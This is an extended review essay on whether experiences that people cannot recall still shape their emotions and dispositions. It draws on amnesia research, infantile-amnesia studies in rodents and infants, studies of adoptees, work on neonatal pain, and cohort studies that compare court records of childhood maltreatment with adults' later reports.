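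According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five patients with amnesia and five healthy people watched sad and funny clips. They described their feelings before the clips, immediately afterwards, after a memory test, and about half an hour later. Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the healthy people recalled six to eight times as many details as the patients, some of whom recalled nothing. Yet all five patients remained sad after the sad clips and happy after the funny ones. One woman, who had cried for several minutes, could not remember any details of what she had seen, but her sadness lasted well over half an hour.

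The sadness also lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy people. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that in two patients it did not fade at all during the experiment. A healthy viewer can tell herself that it was only a film, but Feinstein suggests that people who don't know why they are sad cannot deal with the feeling. One patient told him that she simply accepts good feelings, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why".

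The hippocampus also helps to switch off the body's stress response, so damage to it might prolong sadness whether or not patients know why they are sad. The psychologist Merel Kindt, quoted in National Geographic, pointed out that the researchers could have tested Feinstein's idea by telling some patients why they were sad. If those patients had then cheered up more quickly than patients who were told nothing, the missing explanation would probably have been the cause. Kindt still considered the data strong.

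In *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) describe a similar experiment with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 matched healthy people. The patients' sadness and happiness again outlasted their memory of the films. According to Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains*, four patients could recall nothing about the films, yet all four reported feeling sad after the memory test, and three still felt sad half an hour later.

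These results concern how long an emotion lasts and do not show that the patients learned anything. The sad patients may have been readier to cry or take offence for half an hour, which would count as a short-lived disposition, but nothing suggests that they reacted differently to sad events a week later. The experiments do show that a person's mood can depend on something she can't recall, and that she may try and fail to explain it.

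### Relationships over months

Researchers rarely follow an amnesic patient for long in laboratory experiments, but therapists sometimes do. Moore, Salas and colleagues (2017), in *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient*, describe 72 weekly sessions with JL, a 38-year-old man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen three years earlier. On a story-recall test with 50 units of information, he recalled 5 immediately and 3 after a delay. Cues did not help him much, so Moore and colleagues believe that he failed to store new information. If they are right, JL had no stored memory of the sessions that a better question might have helped him recall.

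When the therapist Paul Moore collected JL, a patient with amnesia, from reception, JL appeared not to remember Moore's name, the room or the layout of the building. In the early sessions he didn't ask who Moore was or why they were meeting. Moore and colleagues nevertheless report that the relationship went through three phases: JL at first rejected what Moore offered, then began to accept some of it, and finally made full use of the sessions. Before this, the longest treatment of such a patient in the literature had lasted eight sessions. That patient, Mr N, gradually found his analyst more familiar and felt more comfortable with him, although he did not recall ever meeting him.

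JL also returned to topics from earlier meetings, especially sport. He enjoyed golf and watched it on television, so he would have talked about it with strangers too, though returning to it could also be a sign that he had retained something from the previous week. His running conflict with the nurses can also be explained without any lasting effect of earlier quarrels. He wanted his insulin about ten minutes before breakfast but often got it after breakfast, so on many mornings he had a fresh reason to be angry.

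The relationship raises a more difficult problem, because Moore remembered all of it. By the sixtieth week he knew which subjects upset JL and when to leave him in silence, and he had probably become fond of him. JL could have been responding to Moore's greater skill and ease without having learned anything himself. In that case, their history would have affected JL through Moore's memory. One test would have been for JL to have an occasional session with a stranger, an equally experienced therapist who had read all of Moore's notes. If JL had been as open with the stranger as with Moore, his past sessions with Moore would probably not have been the reason for his openness.

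Moore was also the report's first author and judged how the relationship had changed. The report describes the phases in psychoanalytic terms, and another observer might have divided the year and a half differently or seen no phases at all. There was no comparison patient, and JL might have become friendlier anyway as he got used to living in the unit. The report is useful mainly because it covers a period that experiments don't and its details suggest what to test.

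In *Like a rolling stone*, Moore and Turnbull (2022) describe a second patient, GA. Moore saw him 56 times over 18 months and recorded the sessions. When GA was 19, surgeons operating to remove a cyst cut part of his fornix, a bundle of fibres leading from the hippocampus. In his first session, GA told Moore three times about a rich schoolfriend who received a car for his birthday, and the make of the car changed with each telling. When people asked his age, he always said 18 or 19, although seven years had passed since the operation.

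GA's case shows how hard it is to establish that someone has no memory of an event. His mother died shortly after his operation. According to his brain injury service, he attended the funeral but did not remember it, and did not know she was dead. But in a session with Moore he said that his mother was gone, and that he thought she had died around 2010, after his operation. He said he doesn't think of her as dead when he wakes up, and that he has got used to it "in one way" because it happened so long ago. He also addressed his therapist as Paul and knew what time the session would end.

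He had therefore learned some facts since his operation, perhaps because people had repeated them so often. Talking about his mother sometimes made him grieve as if he were hearing of her death for the first time. Even then, he could say why he was sad, so his grief is not an example of a feeling whose cause he had forgotten. If he trusted Moore more after a year, this may also have been because he knew that Moore was the man he talked to on Fridays. Moore and Turnbull think that both patients benefited from therapy, but GA's benefit may have come partly from knowing such facts.

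### Few patients, faint memories and narrow effects

Most of these studies involve a handful of people, and some involve only one. A single well-documented case is enough to show that such learning can happen, though chance and the peculiarities of one damaged brain remain possible explanations. But similar results have come from H.M. after surgery, from heavy drinkers with Korsakoff's syndrome and from patients with a damaged hippocampus, and unrelated peculiarities would be unlikely to keep having the same effect. The published cases are probably also a biased selection, because clinics that tested a patient's preferences and found no effect would have had little reason to publish. The small samples leave it uncertain how common or strong the effects are, but they are not a good reason to doubt that the effects exist.

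Residual memory is harder to exclude. To choose between two men, a patient need only remember which one was bad, and a short memory test could miss that. One way to check would be to make patients guess which man had done the bad things. If they guessed no better than chance but still preferred the good man, their preference would not depend on knowing the answer. If they guessed well, the result would be ambiguous. A patient might guess right because he remembers, or because he dislikes one of the men and infers that he must be the villain, as Olson and Fazio suspected their students had done. Boswell and the patient in Bechara's experiment who had damage only to the hippocampus are the best evidence against residual memory as the explanation, because both learned a response but failed to learn the relevant facts. The film experiments give some support too, because patients who could recall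 nothing still felt sad, although a person who cannot recall a film may still recognise a scene from it.

Even if some patients kept a trace of factual knowledge, they had no memory of acquiring it. A patient who knows only that a man is bad, but not how he knows it, is still affected by an episode he cannot recall. So this objection is a much bigger problem for the claim that feelings can be learned without any knowledge than for the claim that they can persist without episodic memory.

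The preference for the good man survived about 20 days, so not all the effects are fleeting. Twenty days is long enough to rule out a lingering mood, because the patients would have had many other moods in the meantime. The moods lasted only half an hour, and Johnson and colleagues tested the melodies after five minutes. But 20 days is only about a seven-hundredth of the 38 years between the bite and the woman's fortieth birthday. The reports on JL and GA cover longer periods but can't show that the effect of any particular experience lasted through them, since the sessions continued every week.

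None of these experiments came close to changing someone's character. Boswell preferred one person to two others, but there is no sign that he became more trusting in general. A patient who sweats at the sight of a blue slide hasn't become an anxious person. Most amnesic patients also formed their characters before their injuries, in years that many of them remember well, so their existing traits are little evidence that forgotten experience shapes character. Better evidence would be a broad change that began after the injury, such as a patient growing suspicious of everyone after years of unkind treatment that he can't recall.

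Researchers couldn't ethically mistreat people with amnesia to see how it changes them, but differences between care homes may already provide a comparison. Feinstein and colleagues were concerned that routine neglect by nursing-home staff leaves patients sad, frustrated and lonely even when they can't remember why. Researchers could follow residents with dense amnesia in good and bad homes, then see how they behave towards unfamiliar people after moving somewhere new. They would have to assess the residents before they entered the first home, because an already suspicious person may provoke worse treatment.

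## The lasting effects of forgotten infancy

People with healthy brains also cannot recall years of their lives. Most adults trace their first memory of a particular event to about age three or four, according to the psychologist Tristan Yates's article *Episodic-like memory in infancy*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies. Freud called the earlier gap in memory infantile amnesia. The bite that made the woman afraid of dogs falls within that gap, so it is not unusual that she cannot remember it.

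### Why adults cannot recall infancy

She may be unable to remember the bite for any of three reasons. Her brain may never have formed a memory of it (failed encoding), the memory may have formed and later decayed (failed storage), or it may still exist but not respond to ordinary cues (failed retrieval). In that last case, the memory would be dormant if an unusual cue could still retrieve it and inaccessible if not. If encoding or storage failed completely, she would have no memory trace that identifies the episode. The bite could still have left her afraid, just as the patient with hippocampal damage sweated at a signal without knowing that a horn had followed it.

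Alberini and Travaglia (2017), in *Infantile Amnesia*, contrast the view that an infant's brain is too immature to consolidate memories with the view that retrieval fails. Babies do learn and retain some things. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Learning to remember*, describe experiments in which researchers tie a baby's ankle to a mobile with a ribbon, so that kicking moves the mobile. Later they hang up the mobile without connecting the ribbon and count the kicks. Two-month-olds usually forget within a day or two, but babies who had a reminder every three weeks still kicked when they were over seven months old. Babies who had the reminders without the original training did not, so the reminders alone could not explain the kicking. In a similar task with a toy train, children who learned at six months and had five reminders still remembered at two years.

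These babies retained something for much longer than a day, but kicking at a mobile could be a habit, so it doesn't show that a baby can remember a particular afternoon. Psychologists disagree about which kind of memory the task measures.

Brain imaging offers a more direct test of encoding. Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, scanned 26 infants aged from four months to two years while they were awake and looking at photographs of unfamiliar faces, objects and scenes. About a minute after an infant first saw a picture, the researchers showed it again beside a new one of the same kind and measured which the infant looked at longer. The hippocampus had been more active when infants first saw the pictures they later preferred to the new ones. This relation was reliable only in infants over a year old, and ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Confirm Babies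 Really Are Storing Memories* reports that 11 of the 13 in this group showed it. The visual parts of the brain responded equally well in younger infants, so poorer scans probably do not explain the difference between the age groups.

Yates and colleagues conclude that something after encoding may be more responsible for infantile amnesia than a failure to encode. Their study makes it unlikely that a two-year-old's brain is incapable of encoding a dog bite. But the infants had to remember single pictures for a minute, which is very different from remembering what happened in a garden for a year. Yates also points out that researchers have traditionally taken longer looking at the familiar picture as a sign of incomplete encoding. ScienceAlert notes that what happens to these early memories afterwards is still unresolved.

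The growing brain may disrupt early memories. New cells form rapidly in an infant's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, and make new connections there. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy* (Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues, 2014) reports that infant mice forgot less when researchers slowed the production of new cells after the mice had learned something. Infant guinea pigs and degus, which produce most of these cells before birth, did not show the usual forgetting.

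Another possibility is that the memory is weak from the start. In *Noradrenergic signaling mediates cortical early tagging and storage of remote memory*, a 2022 study, infant mice that received drugs just before training to boost the effects of noradrenaline kept a fear they would otherwise have lost. Because the drugs acted during learning, they may have strengthened the memory as it formed. The experiments on new cells are better evidence that something goes wrong after learning, but they don't show whether the new connections erase a memory or only make it harder to retrieve.

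### Recovering infant memories in rats and mice

Rodents also have infantile amnesia, which suggests that the late development of language and a sense of self cannot fully explain it in people. *From Resilience to Vulnerability*, a review of research on early stress, describes rats that twice heard a burst of noise followed by a shock to the foot. Immediately afterwards, 16-day-old and 23-day-old rats were equally afraid of the noise. Two days later, the older rats were still very afraid of it, but the younger ones had lost much of their fear.

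This result does not fit the story of the woman and the dog well. The young rats lost most of their fear, rather than keeping it and forgetting its origin. If two-year-old children are similar, a single bite might make a child afraid for a while and then have little visible effect. The woman may be afraid at forty only because something revived her fear or maintained it, as years of avoiding dogs could.

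In *Infantile amnesia reflects a developmental critical period for hippocampal learning*, Travaglia, Bisaz and colleagues (2016) showed how reminders can revive such a fear. Seventeen-day-old rats received a shock when they stepped from the lit compartment of a box into the dark one, but they soon stopped hesitating to enter it again. Later, the researchers returned them to the box and then gave them a shock in a different place. After these reminders, the rats developed a lasting avoidance of the dark compartment. Rats that had the reminders without the original training did not.

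The record was dormant, since an outside event restored the response without any intervention in the brain. The reminder included a new shock, so the experiment resembles a test of savings. But the recovered fear was specific to the place where the rats had learned it, so some record of that place must have survived. A child who had got over a bite could perhaps become strongly afraid after a minor scare at six. She might remember the scare and think it was the whole cause of her fear, although another child would soon have forgotten it.

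In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) used mice genetically modified so that a drug would label the cells that were active during learning. The labelled cells then produced a protein that made them respond to light. The researchers gave 17-day-old mice the drug and shocks in a box, and put them back in the box 15, 30 or 90 days later. The mice hardly froze without light. They froze when light switched on the labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, and stopped freezing when the light went off.

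Three control experiments support the claim that this was the fear the mice had learned in the box. Light had no effect on mice trained without the labelling drug. It also had no effect when the researchers had labelled cells active in the home cage, or in a different, harmless box. The light caused freezing only when it reactivated cells that had been active during the frightening episode, so the freezing was not a general reaction to light or to activity in that part of the brain.

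Being in the box did not bring the fear back, but stimulating the cells did, so the record was inaccessible. But recovery was far from complete. The mice froze for 14 to 24 per cent of the time under the light, whereas mice trained as adults froze for 61 to 72 per cent of the time without it. Guskjolen and colleagues suggest that switching on all the cells at once imitates natural recall badly, and that part of the original trace may also have degraded. They think infantile forgetting is most likely a mixture of failed storage and failed retrieval.

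Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, also recovered a fear learned at 17 days by stimulating labelled cells in adult mice. Other mice had explored a box in infancy without being shocked. When these mice were 63 days old, the researchers stimulated the cells labelled during that early visit while shocking the mice in a different place. Afterwards the mice froze in the box from infancy, but not in an unfamiliar box.

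The intervention had made an inaccessible record of a place retrievable by natural means. It had also given the mice a false fear of it. Anyone watching them freeze in the old box might reasonably infer that something had frightened them there as infants, and would be wrong. A response can therefore depend on a real memory from infancy and still be misleading about what happened then. (The researchers knew better only because they had kept an external record.)

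The same study found that an event before birth can change how much an animal forgets. Power and colleagues injected pregnant mice with either a substance that imitates a viral infection or an immune molecule released during such infections. Male offspring trained to fear a box at 17 days of age still feared it eight days later, when ordinary infant mice had forgotten it. Female offspring forgot as usual. The box alone brought back the males' fear, so their memory had not become dormant or inaccessible. Two children might likewise have the same fright and differ in what they retain because of something that happened to their mothers during pregnancy, although nobody has shown this for a dog bite.

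Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, studied the retrosplenial cortex, a region outside the hippocampus that helps adults retrieve old memories. They labelled cells there while 17-day-old mice were learning to fear a box, so that a drug could later reactivate those cells. Giving the drug a week later did not restore the forgotten fear, but giving it after 33 days did, more strongly in the original box than in a different one. Reactivating labelled cells in two other regions had no such effect.

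This intervention could not reactivate the record after the first week but could at a later age, so a researcher who had stopped then would have found no sign of it. In the meantime, the cells had lost many of the small projections that receive signals from other cells, and Jin and colleagues think this pruning may help explain the change. They did not manipulate the pruning, though, so something else that matured during the month could be responsible. They also found that silencing the corresponding cells in adults did not prevent recall after a week, so these cells can help bring back a memory without being necessary for ordinary recall.

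These experiments show that retrieval failure explains part of infantile forgetting in rodents, but not that infant memories influence behaviour while they are forgotten.

### A place that makes learning easier

A study of rats provides better evidence of such an influence. Contreras, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Context memory formed in medial prefrontal cortex during infancy enhances learning*, put infant male rats in an arena with two objects for five minutes, took the rats out for five minutes, and then put them back for another five with one object moved. The rats did this on four days between the ages of 18 and 24 days, with different objects each time and no reward or punishment. When the rats were about 80 days old, the researchers tested whether they could remember where objects had been three hours earlier. Rats like to explore an object that has moved, so the time they spend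 on it measures their memory.

In the first minute of the test, the 17 rats with this early experience clearly preferred the moved object. The 18 rats that had never been in the arena as infants did not, and neither did 17 others that had seen one object replaced by a new one instead of moved. Further experiments suggested that the first group benefited from having learned about the place, rather than from having practised noticing when things move. Twelve rats that had visited the arena as infants while the objects stayed the same did just as well. Another 12 that had seen the objects move showed no benefit when they took the adult test in a different room, with different surroundings and a different experimenter.

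The rats showed no memory of any single visit. When Contreras and colleagues let infant rats see an arrangement once and moved an object 60 days later, the rats did not notice. The record of the place was still usable, much as a person can know a house well without recalling any of the visits on which she learned her way around. The records of the separate visits may have been lost, but the researchers did not try to reactivate them, so they may only have been inaccessible.

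Blocking activity in a small part of the prefrontal cortex during the adult test removed the advantage. The same treatment didn't stop ordinary adult rats from remembering object positions for 18 minutes, so it did not simply make them unable to do the task. Rats first exposed at 25 to 31 days of age, or in adolescence, gained no advantage, and neither did infants that the researchers kept awake for 90 minutes after each visit. Contreras and colleagues regard the conclusion that age matters as tentative because the groups were small.

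It is hard to explain why the rats that had seen an object replaced did not remember better as adults, since they had spent just as long in the same arena and should have learned about the place too. Contreras and colleagues suggest that the new objects distracted these rats, but found no sign that they were more interested in the objects. The study shows that a few early visits affected a narrow disposition, but not that they made the rats cleverer in general. Both groups that had seen changes had higher resting activity in and around the hippocampus as adults, but only one of them remembered better, and only in a familiar room. The woman's fear of dogs would be similarly narrow if it never spread any further.

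### A language nobody remembers hearing

Children adopted from abroad often suddenly stop hearing the language of their birth country. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) studied three groups of girls in Montreal, 48 in all, aged 9 to 17. The first group had come from China at an average age of 12.8 months, had heard only French since then, and had no conscious memory of Chinese. The second spoke both Chinese and French, and the third spoke only French and had never learned Chinese.

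The girls lay in a scanner and compared the pitch patterns at the end of short nonsense phrases. In Chinese, changing the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, so Chinese speakers process these patterns as language. The adoptees and the bilingual girls both used a region on the left side of the brain. The French-only girls did not use this region and relied more on the right side, as people tend to do for pitch that carries no linguistic meaning. All three groups could do the task, so the main finding is a difference in where the brain processed the sounds, which does not measure how much Chinese the adoptees had kept.

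A brain scan alone doesn't show that this difference is useful, so *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention* (Choi, Broersma and Cutler, 2017) tested whether adoptees could relearn lost sounds faster than other people could learn them. The study compared 29 Dutch-speaking adults who had been adopted from Korea as children and knew no Korean with 29 similar adults without that background. Korean has three consonants that all sound something like "t" to a Dutch speaker, and they distinguish the words for moon, daughter and mask. During a short training course, the adoptees learned to tell these consonants apart faster than the others did. They could also apply what they had learned to consonants not included in the training.

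About half the adoptees had left Korea at three to five months, before most babies understand more than a few words, and they had the same advantage as those who left at 17 months or later. None of the younger group could plausibly remember a conversation from Korea. Yet early exposure still affected how they learned decades later, which is a savings effect. Training could bring the record of the sounds back into use, so that record had been dormant. The result gives no evidence that a record of any particular occasion also survived.

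An earlier study, *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003), found no such effect in eight adults who had been adopted from Korea to France between the ages of three and eight. They were no better than French people at recognising Korean sentences, and their brains did not respond to Korean in any special way. With only eight participants, the study could easily have missed a weak effect. The adoptees also had no training, whereas Choi and colleagues' participants gained their clearest advantage through training. Hearing a few sentences may have been a poor cue for any remaining memory of the language.

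Early hardship probably does not explain why the adoptees responded better to the sounds of their birth language. If it had harmed their brains, they should have learned more slowly, if anything. Genes are harder to exclude, because the adoptees had Chinese or Korean ancestry and most of the people in the comparison groups did not. Testing people of Korean ancestry who had grown up in Dutch-speaking homes from birth would help, as would training Korean adoptees on Chinese tones. If the Korean adoptees had no advantage with Chinese tones, a general inherited talent for speech sounds could not explain their advantage with Korean.

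The adoptees had also heard their birth language in the womb, and these studies cannot separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of hearing it in the months after birth. But in both periods they were hearing a language, and the effect depends on which language they heard. Birth-language retention therefore meets the condition that an experience must shape a disposition through what the subject perceived. It is probably the clearest human case in this area, although an ear for Korean consonants is not really a character trait.

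### Pain in the first days of life

Circumcision soon after birth is an example of a more painful experience. Taddio, Katz and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of neonatal circumcision on pain response during subsequent routine vaccination*, filmed 87 boys having routine injections at four or six months. Thirty-two had not been circumcised, 29 had been circumcised after receiving an anaesthetic cream, and 26 after receiving a placebo cream. Observers who did not know which group each boy was in rated his pain from the films.

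On a 10-centimetre scale, pain ratings rose after the injection by 5.1 centimetres in boys circumcised with the inactive cream and by 3.1 in uncircumcised boys. Crying also increased more than twice as much in the inactive-cream group as in the uncircumcised group. Boys circumcised with the anaesthetic came in between. The difference was substantial, even though the injection came several months after a procedure that the circumcised boys will not remember.

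Parents had decided whether their sons would be circumcised, so the circumcised and uncircumcised boys may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Families who chose circumcision might have had sons with a different inherited sensitivity to pain, or might have comforted them differently. This is less of a problem when comparing the two creams, because an earlier trial had assigned them at random. Random assignment tends to even out prenatal and genetic differences, but the groups were small and not every boy from the trial took part in the follow-up.

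The creams also help to separate pain from injury. Both groups had the same operation and the same wound, so if the boys given the anaesthetic later reacted less, the signals from their nerves must have made a difference. But strong pain signals can make the spinal cord more responsive even if the baby feels and learns nothing. This would be a bodily effect of the operation, more like the fever from an infected bite than the fright of being bitten. The cream would prevent this too, so the experiment can't show whether the later reactions came from the experience of pain or from a change in the spinal cord.

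If the boys had learned something from the operation, they might have become upset before any needle touched them, when somebody laid them on a table or cleaned their skin. Another study by Taddio and colleagues, from 2002, found this kind of reaction in newborns of mothers with diabetes. These babies had needed repeated heel pricks in their first day or so. When a nurse later cleaned the back of a hand before taking blood, they grimaced more than babies who had not had the pricks. They had apparently learned that cleaning comes before pain. The groups already differed before birth in whether their mothers had diabetes, although it is hard to see why that would make a baby dislike having its hand cleaned.

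The heel-prick study shows learning over only a day or two, and the circumcision study covers months but doesn't show that the babies learned anything. Neither study followed children long enough to show whether early pain makes people more fearful as adults.

### Children who left institutions

Longer periods of early hardship could plausibly affect much more of a person's character, but their effects are also harder to separate from those of everything else about the child. *The Stress Acceleration Hypothesis of Nightmares* (Nielsen, 2017) reviews research on early adversity and bad dreams. In a survey of 5,020 Hungarian adults, those who said they had been apart from their mothers for at least a month in their first year were more likely to have frequent nightmares. Nobody remembers their first year, so they must have relied on what others had told them. The link with frequent nightmares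 was also not independent of depression.

Differences in babies' temperaments also complicate the link between separation and nightmares. Nielsen cites a study of 987 children in Quebec in which mothers' ratings of a difficult temperament at five months predicted bad dreams at 29 months. An anxious baby may have nightmares whatever happens to her, and may also be harder to look after. Nielsen proposes that early adversity speeds up the development of the brain's emotional systems and ends infantile amnesia too soon, so that memories most people lose influence later dreams. If he is right, some of the people with the worst infancies may also forget them least completely. But separation and nightmares would still be correlated even if no memory from infancy survived.

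The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children whom families in the United Kingdom adopted from Romanian institutions after the communist government fell in December 1989. The government had kept large numbers of children in these institutions, where they often went hungry, spent most of the day in cots and had hardly any individual attention. The timing of the adoptions gave the study an unusual advantage, because how long a child had spent in an institution depended largely on when she was born, rather than on how healthy or likeable she was.

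Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, followed 165 adoptees from Romania into their early twenties and compared them with 52 adoptees born in the United Kingdom. The UK-born adoptees had not suffered early deprivation and had joined their new families before they were six months old. Of the Romanian adoptees, 98 had spent more than six months in an institution and 67 had spent less time or none.

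The 67 children with little or no time in institutions had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had persistently more autistic-like symptoms, more inattention and overactivity, and a greater tendency to approach strangers without the usual caution. As young adults they also had more emotional problems, which had hardly been noticeable at 11 or 15. Low intelligence scores were much more common among them in childhood, but no longer by early adulthood. About a fifth of them had no serious problems at any assessment.

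Some of the differences were large. In a related analysis, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) estimated that about 29 per cent of the young adults with longer deprivation met the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, compared with about 4 per cent of the other adoptees. Being happy to go off with a stranger is closer to what people usually mean by character than learning consonants faster, because it affects how someone treats other people in many situations.

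Genes and events before birth are unlikely to explain most of this. The children with short and long stays came from the same country and often from similarly poor families, so a general difference between Romanian and British parents would not explain why the two groups differed. Researchers often could not find out how much the mothers had drunk or what illnesses ran in their families, but such risks could explain the results only if they were more common among children who happened to be older when the government fell. Most of the children had also entered institutions in their first weeks, before anyone could have sent them there for behaving oddly.

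An experiment in Bucharest dealt with the problem by random assignment. In *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children*, Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) assigned half of 136 children living in institutions, aged 6 to 31 months, to foster care. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay in institutions. Children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109. Genes or pregnancy cannot easily explain the 8-point difference between the assigned groups. However, the difference is evidence about care after the experiment began, some of which came late enough for a child to remember.

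It is less clear whether deprivation changed the children through their experience. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure despite subsequent environmental enrichment* (Mackes et al., 2020) reports brain scans of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as young adults. The Romanian group's brains were on average 8.6 per cent smaller than the British group's, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 0.27 per cent. The difference in brain size statistically accounted for part of the link between deprivation and both lower intelligence and more symptoms of attention-deficit disorder.

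A smaller brain suggests general developmental harm, which hunger or disease could cause without the child learning anything. Mackes and colleagues found that measures of poor nutrition did not account for the difference in brain size, but those measures were crude, and most of the children had suffered both hunger and neglect. A lack of stimulation might also have stunted brain growth by itself. In that case, the harm would have come from having too little experience, not from anything the children learned.

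The lack of caution with strangers is easier to understand as something the children learned. When an institution's staff change constantly, a child can't rely on any one adult, so it makes sense to approach whoever comes in. A child with one devoted nurse would have learned something else. To test this, researchers would need to compare children in the same institution who had the same food and medical care but different numbers of carers. The study of adoptees could not make this comparison, and many of them kept the tendency even after years with the same loving parents had given them good reason to learn otherwise.

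The study also grouped people by how long they had spent in an institution, not by what they could remember. Some children were nearly three and a half when they left Romania and may have kept a few memories of it, while a child adopted at seven months almost certainly kept none. The harm in the longer-stay group therefore cannot all be attributed to forgotten experience.

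## Childhood maltreatment with and without later recall

Researchers can roughly separate people who remember childhood abuse or neglect from those who do not. Courts document what happened to some children, and when researchers ask the same people about their childhoods twenty years later, some report no maltreatment. If forgotten maltreatment harms people as much as remembered maltreatment does, the people who report none should be about as unwell as those who report it.

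### A court record and no report

The best-known study of this kind began in 1986 with 908 people from a metropolitan county in the American Midwest. Courts had substantiated their physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect between 1967 and 1971, when they were under 12. The researchers matched them with 667 people of the same age, sex, race and approximate social class who had no such record. They interviewed 1,196 people from both groups, at an average age of about 29, and asked whether anyone had abused or neglected them before they were 12. The interviewers did not know who had a court record.

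Danese and Widom (2020) compared people with a court record of childhood maltreatment, their own report of it, both or neither. The outcomes were depression, dysthymia (a long-lasting low mood), generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, antisocial personality disorder, and alcohol and drug problems. According to King's College London's *Personal accounts of childhood maltreatment matter more for mental health* (2020), people with both a record and a report had a 35 per cent higher risk of any disorder than people with neither, and those with only a report had a 29 per cent higher risk. People with a record who reported nothing appeared to have no higher risk.

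The researchers had asked about childhood and mental health in the same interview, so unhappy people might have been readier to describe an unhappy childhood. Danese and Widom (2023), in *Associations Between Objective and Subjective Experiences of Childhood Maltreatment*, therefore used later interviews with 896 of the participants at about age 39 and 807 at about age 41. For each person, they counted the interviews at which symptoms in the past week were above a clinical threshold. The table compares these counts with those of people who had neither a record nor a report of maltreatment, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many interviews above the threshold.

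| Court record | Adult report | People | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 492 | 2.28 (1.65 to 3.15) | 2.30 (1.54 to 3.42) |
| No | Yes | 252 | 1.49 (1.02 to 2.18) | 1.58 (0.99 to 2.52) |
| Yes | No | 173 | 1.37 (0.89 to 2.11) | 1.40 (0.84 to 2.31) |
| No | No | 262 | 1 | 1 |

Danese and Widom conclude that documented maltreatment did not predict a worse course unless people also reported it. But 1.37 is not far below 1.49, and its interval runs from slightly less depression than in the comparison group to more than twice as much. The people with a record and no report were the smallest group, and as with the awareness tests in experiments on implicit learning, the study may have been too small. When Danese and Widom counted symptoms, these people had 21 per cent more depressive symptoms than the comparison group, with an interval that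 only just included no difference, but only 5 per cent more anxiety symptoms.

People with a record of maltreatment who also reported it had about two thirds more episodes of depression than people with a record alone, which supports the claim that those who report their maltreatment do worse. The figures are much weaker evidence that unreported maltreatment does no harm.

Sexual abuse was an exception. People with a court record of it who did not report it had twice as many episodes of depression as the comparison group (1.14 to 3.50), a statistically significant difference, though they had hardly more anxiety. Danese and Widom suggest that some of them remembered the abuse and kept it to themselves. The depression result could also be due to chance, because the paper tests three kinds of maltreatment against two outcomes.

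### Why records and reports disagree

Researchers call measures taken during childhood prospective and later self-reports retrospective. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jessie Baldwin and colleagues combined studies that had used both. As Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) summarise the result in *Research Review*, over half of the people with a prospective measure of maltreatment did not report it later, and over half of those who reported it had no matching prospective measure. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.19.

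Kappa measures how far two measures agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A study of British twins shows why the raw percentage of agreement between childhood assessments and later recall is misleading. *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* (Newbury, Arseneault and colleagues, 2018) used data from 2,055 twins whose homes researchers had visited four times between the ages of 5 and 12. The researchers had identified severe maltreatment in 152 cases. At 18, 180 of the twins reported maltreatment before the age of 12, but only 42 of them were among the 152. The two measures still agreed for 87.9 per cent of the twins, because 1,765 had no maltreatment on either. Two unrelated measures with the same totals would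 have agreed for 85.1 per cent. Actual agreement was therefore 2.8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 14.9, which gives a kappa of 0.19.

We can't infer from a low kappa how many people have forgotten. In the twin study, 72 per cent of those identified in childhood reported no maltreatment at 18. In the Midwest cohort, only 26 per cent of those with a court record reported none at 29, yet kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.25. About half the people without a record in that cohort also reported maltreatment, so a large overlap would have occurred by chance.

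Coleman and colleagues divide the reasons for disagreement into measurement, memory, and people's motives for disclosing or withholding what they know. Measurement contributes. When researchers asked 7,466 adults about childhood adversity twice, 12 years apart, 39 per cent gave inconsistent answers. Courts also use stricter definitions than questionnaires, and most maltreated children never come to the attention of professionals. But agreement is low even in studies that use the same method both times.

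Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psycho-social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, returned to the twins to find out who fails to report maltreatment. They studied the 290 identified by either measure. Compared with people identified by both, those identified only in childhood had more social support and fewer psychiatric problems at 18. Those identified only by their own later reports came from better-off families with less domestic violence, where visiting researchers may have had less reason to suspect maltreatment.

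Support might help people forget maltreatment or think of it differently. But the twins were asked about maltreatment and their mental health at the same age, so good mental health may instead have made them less likely to recall the maltreatment. The group identified by both measures was also very small, so the study could easily have missed other differences.

### From "not reported" to "not recalled"

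People may report an experience they do not recall. Coleman and colleagues note in their review that people learn about their early lives from relatives and social workers. A man who knows only from his aunt that his parents left him alone for days can report neglect without an episodic memory of it. The interviews therefore measured something closer to autobiographical memory than to episodic memory. People with a record of maltreatment who did not report it may include some who neither remember it nor know that it happened, as well as some who remember it and know the facts.

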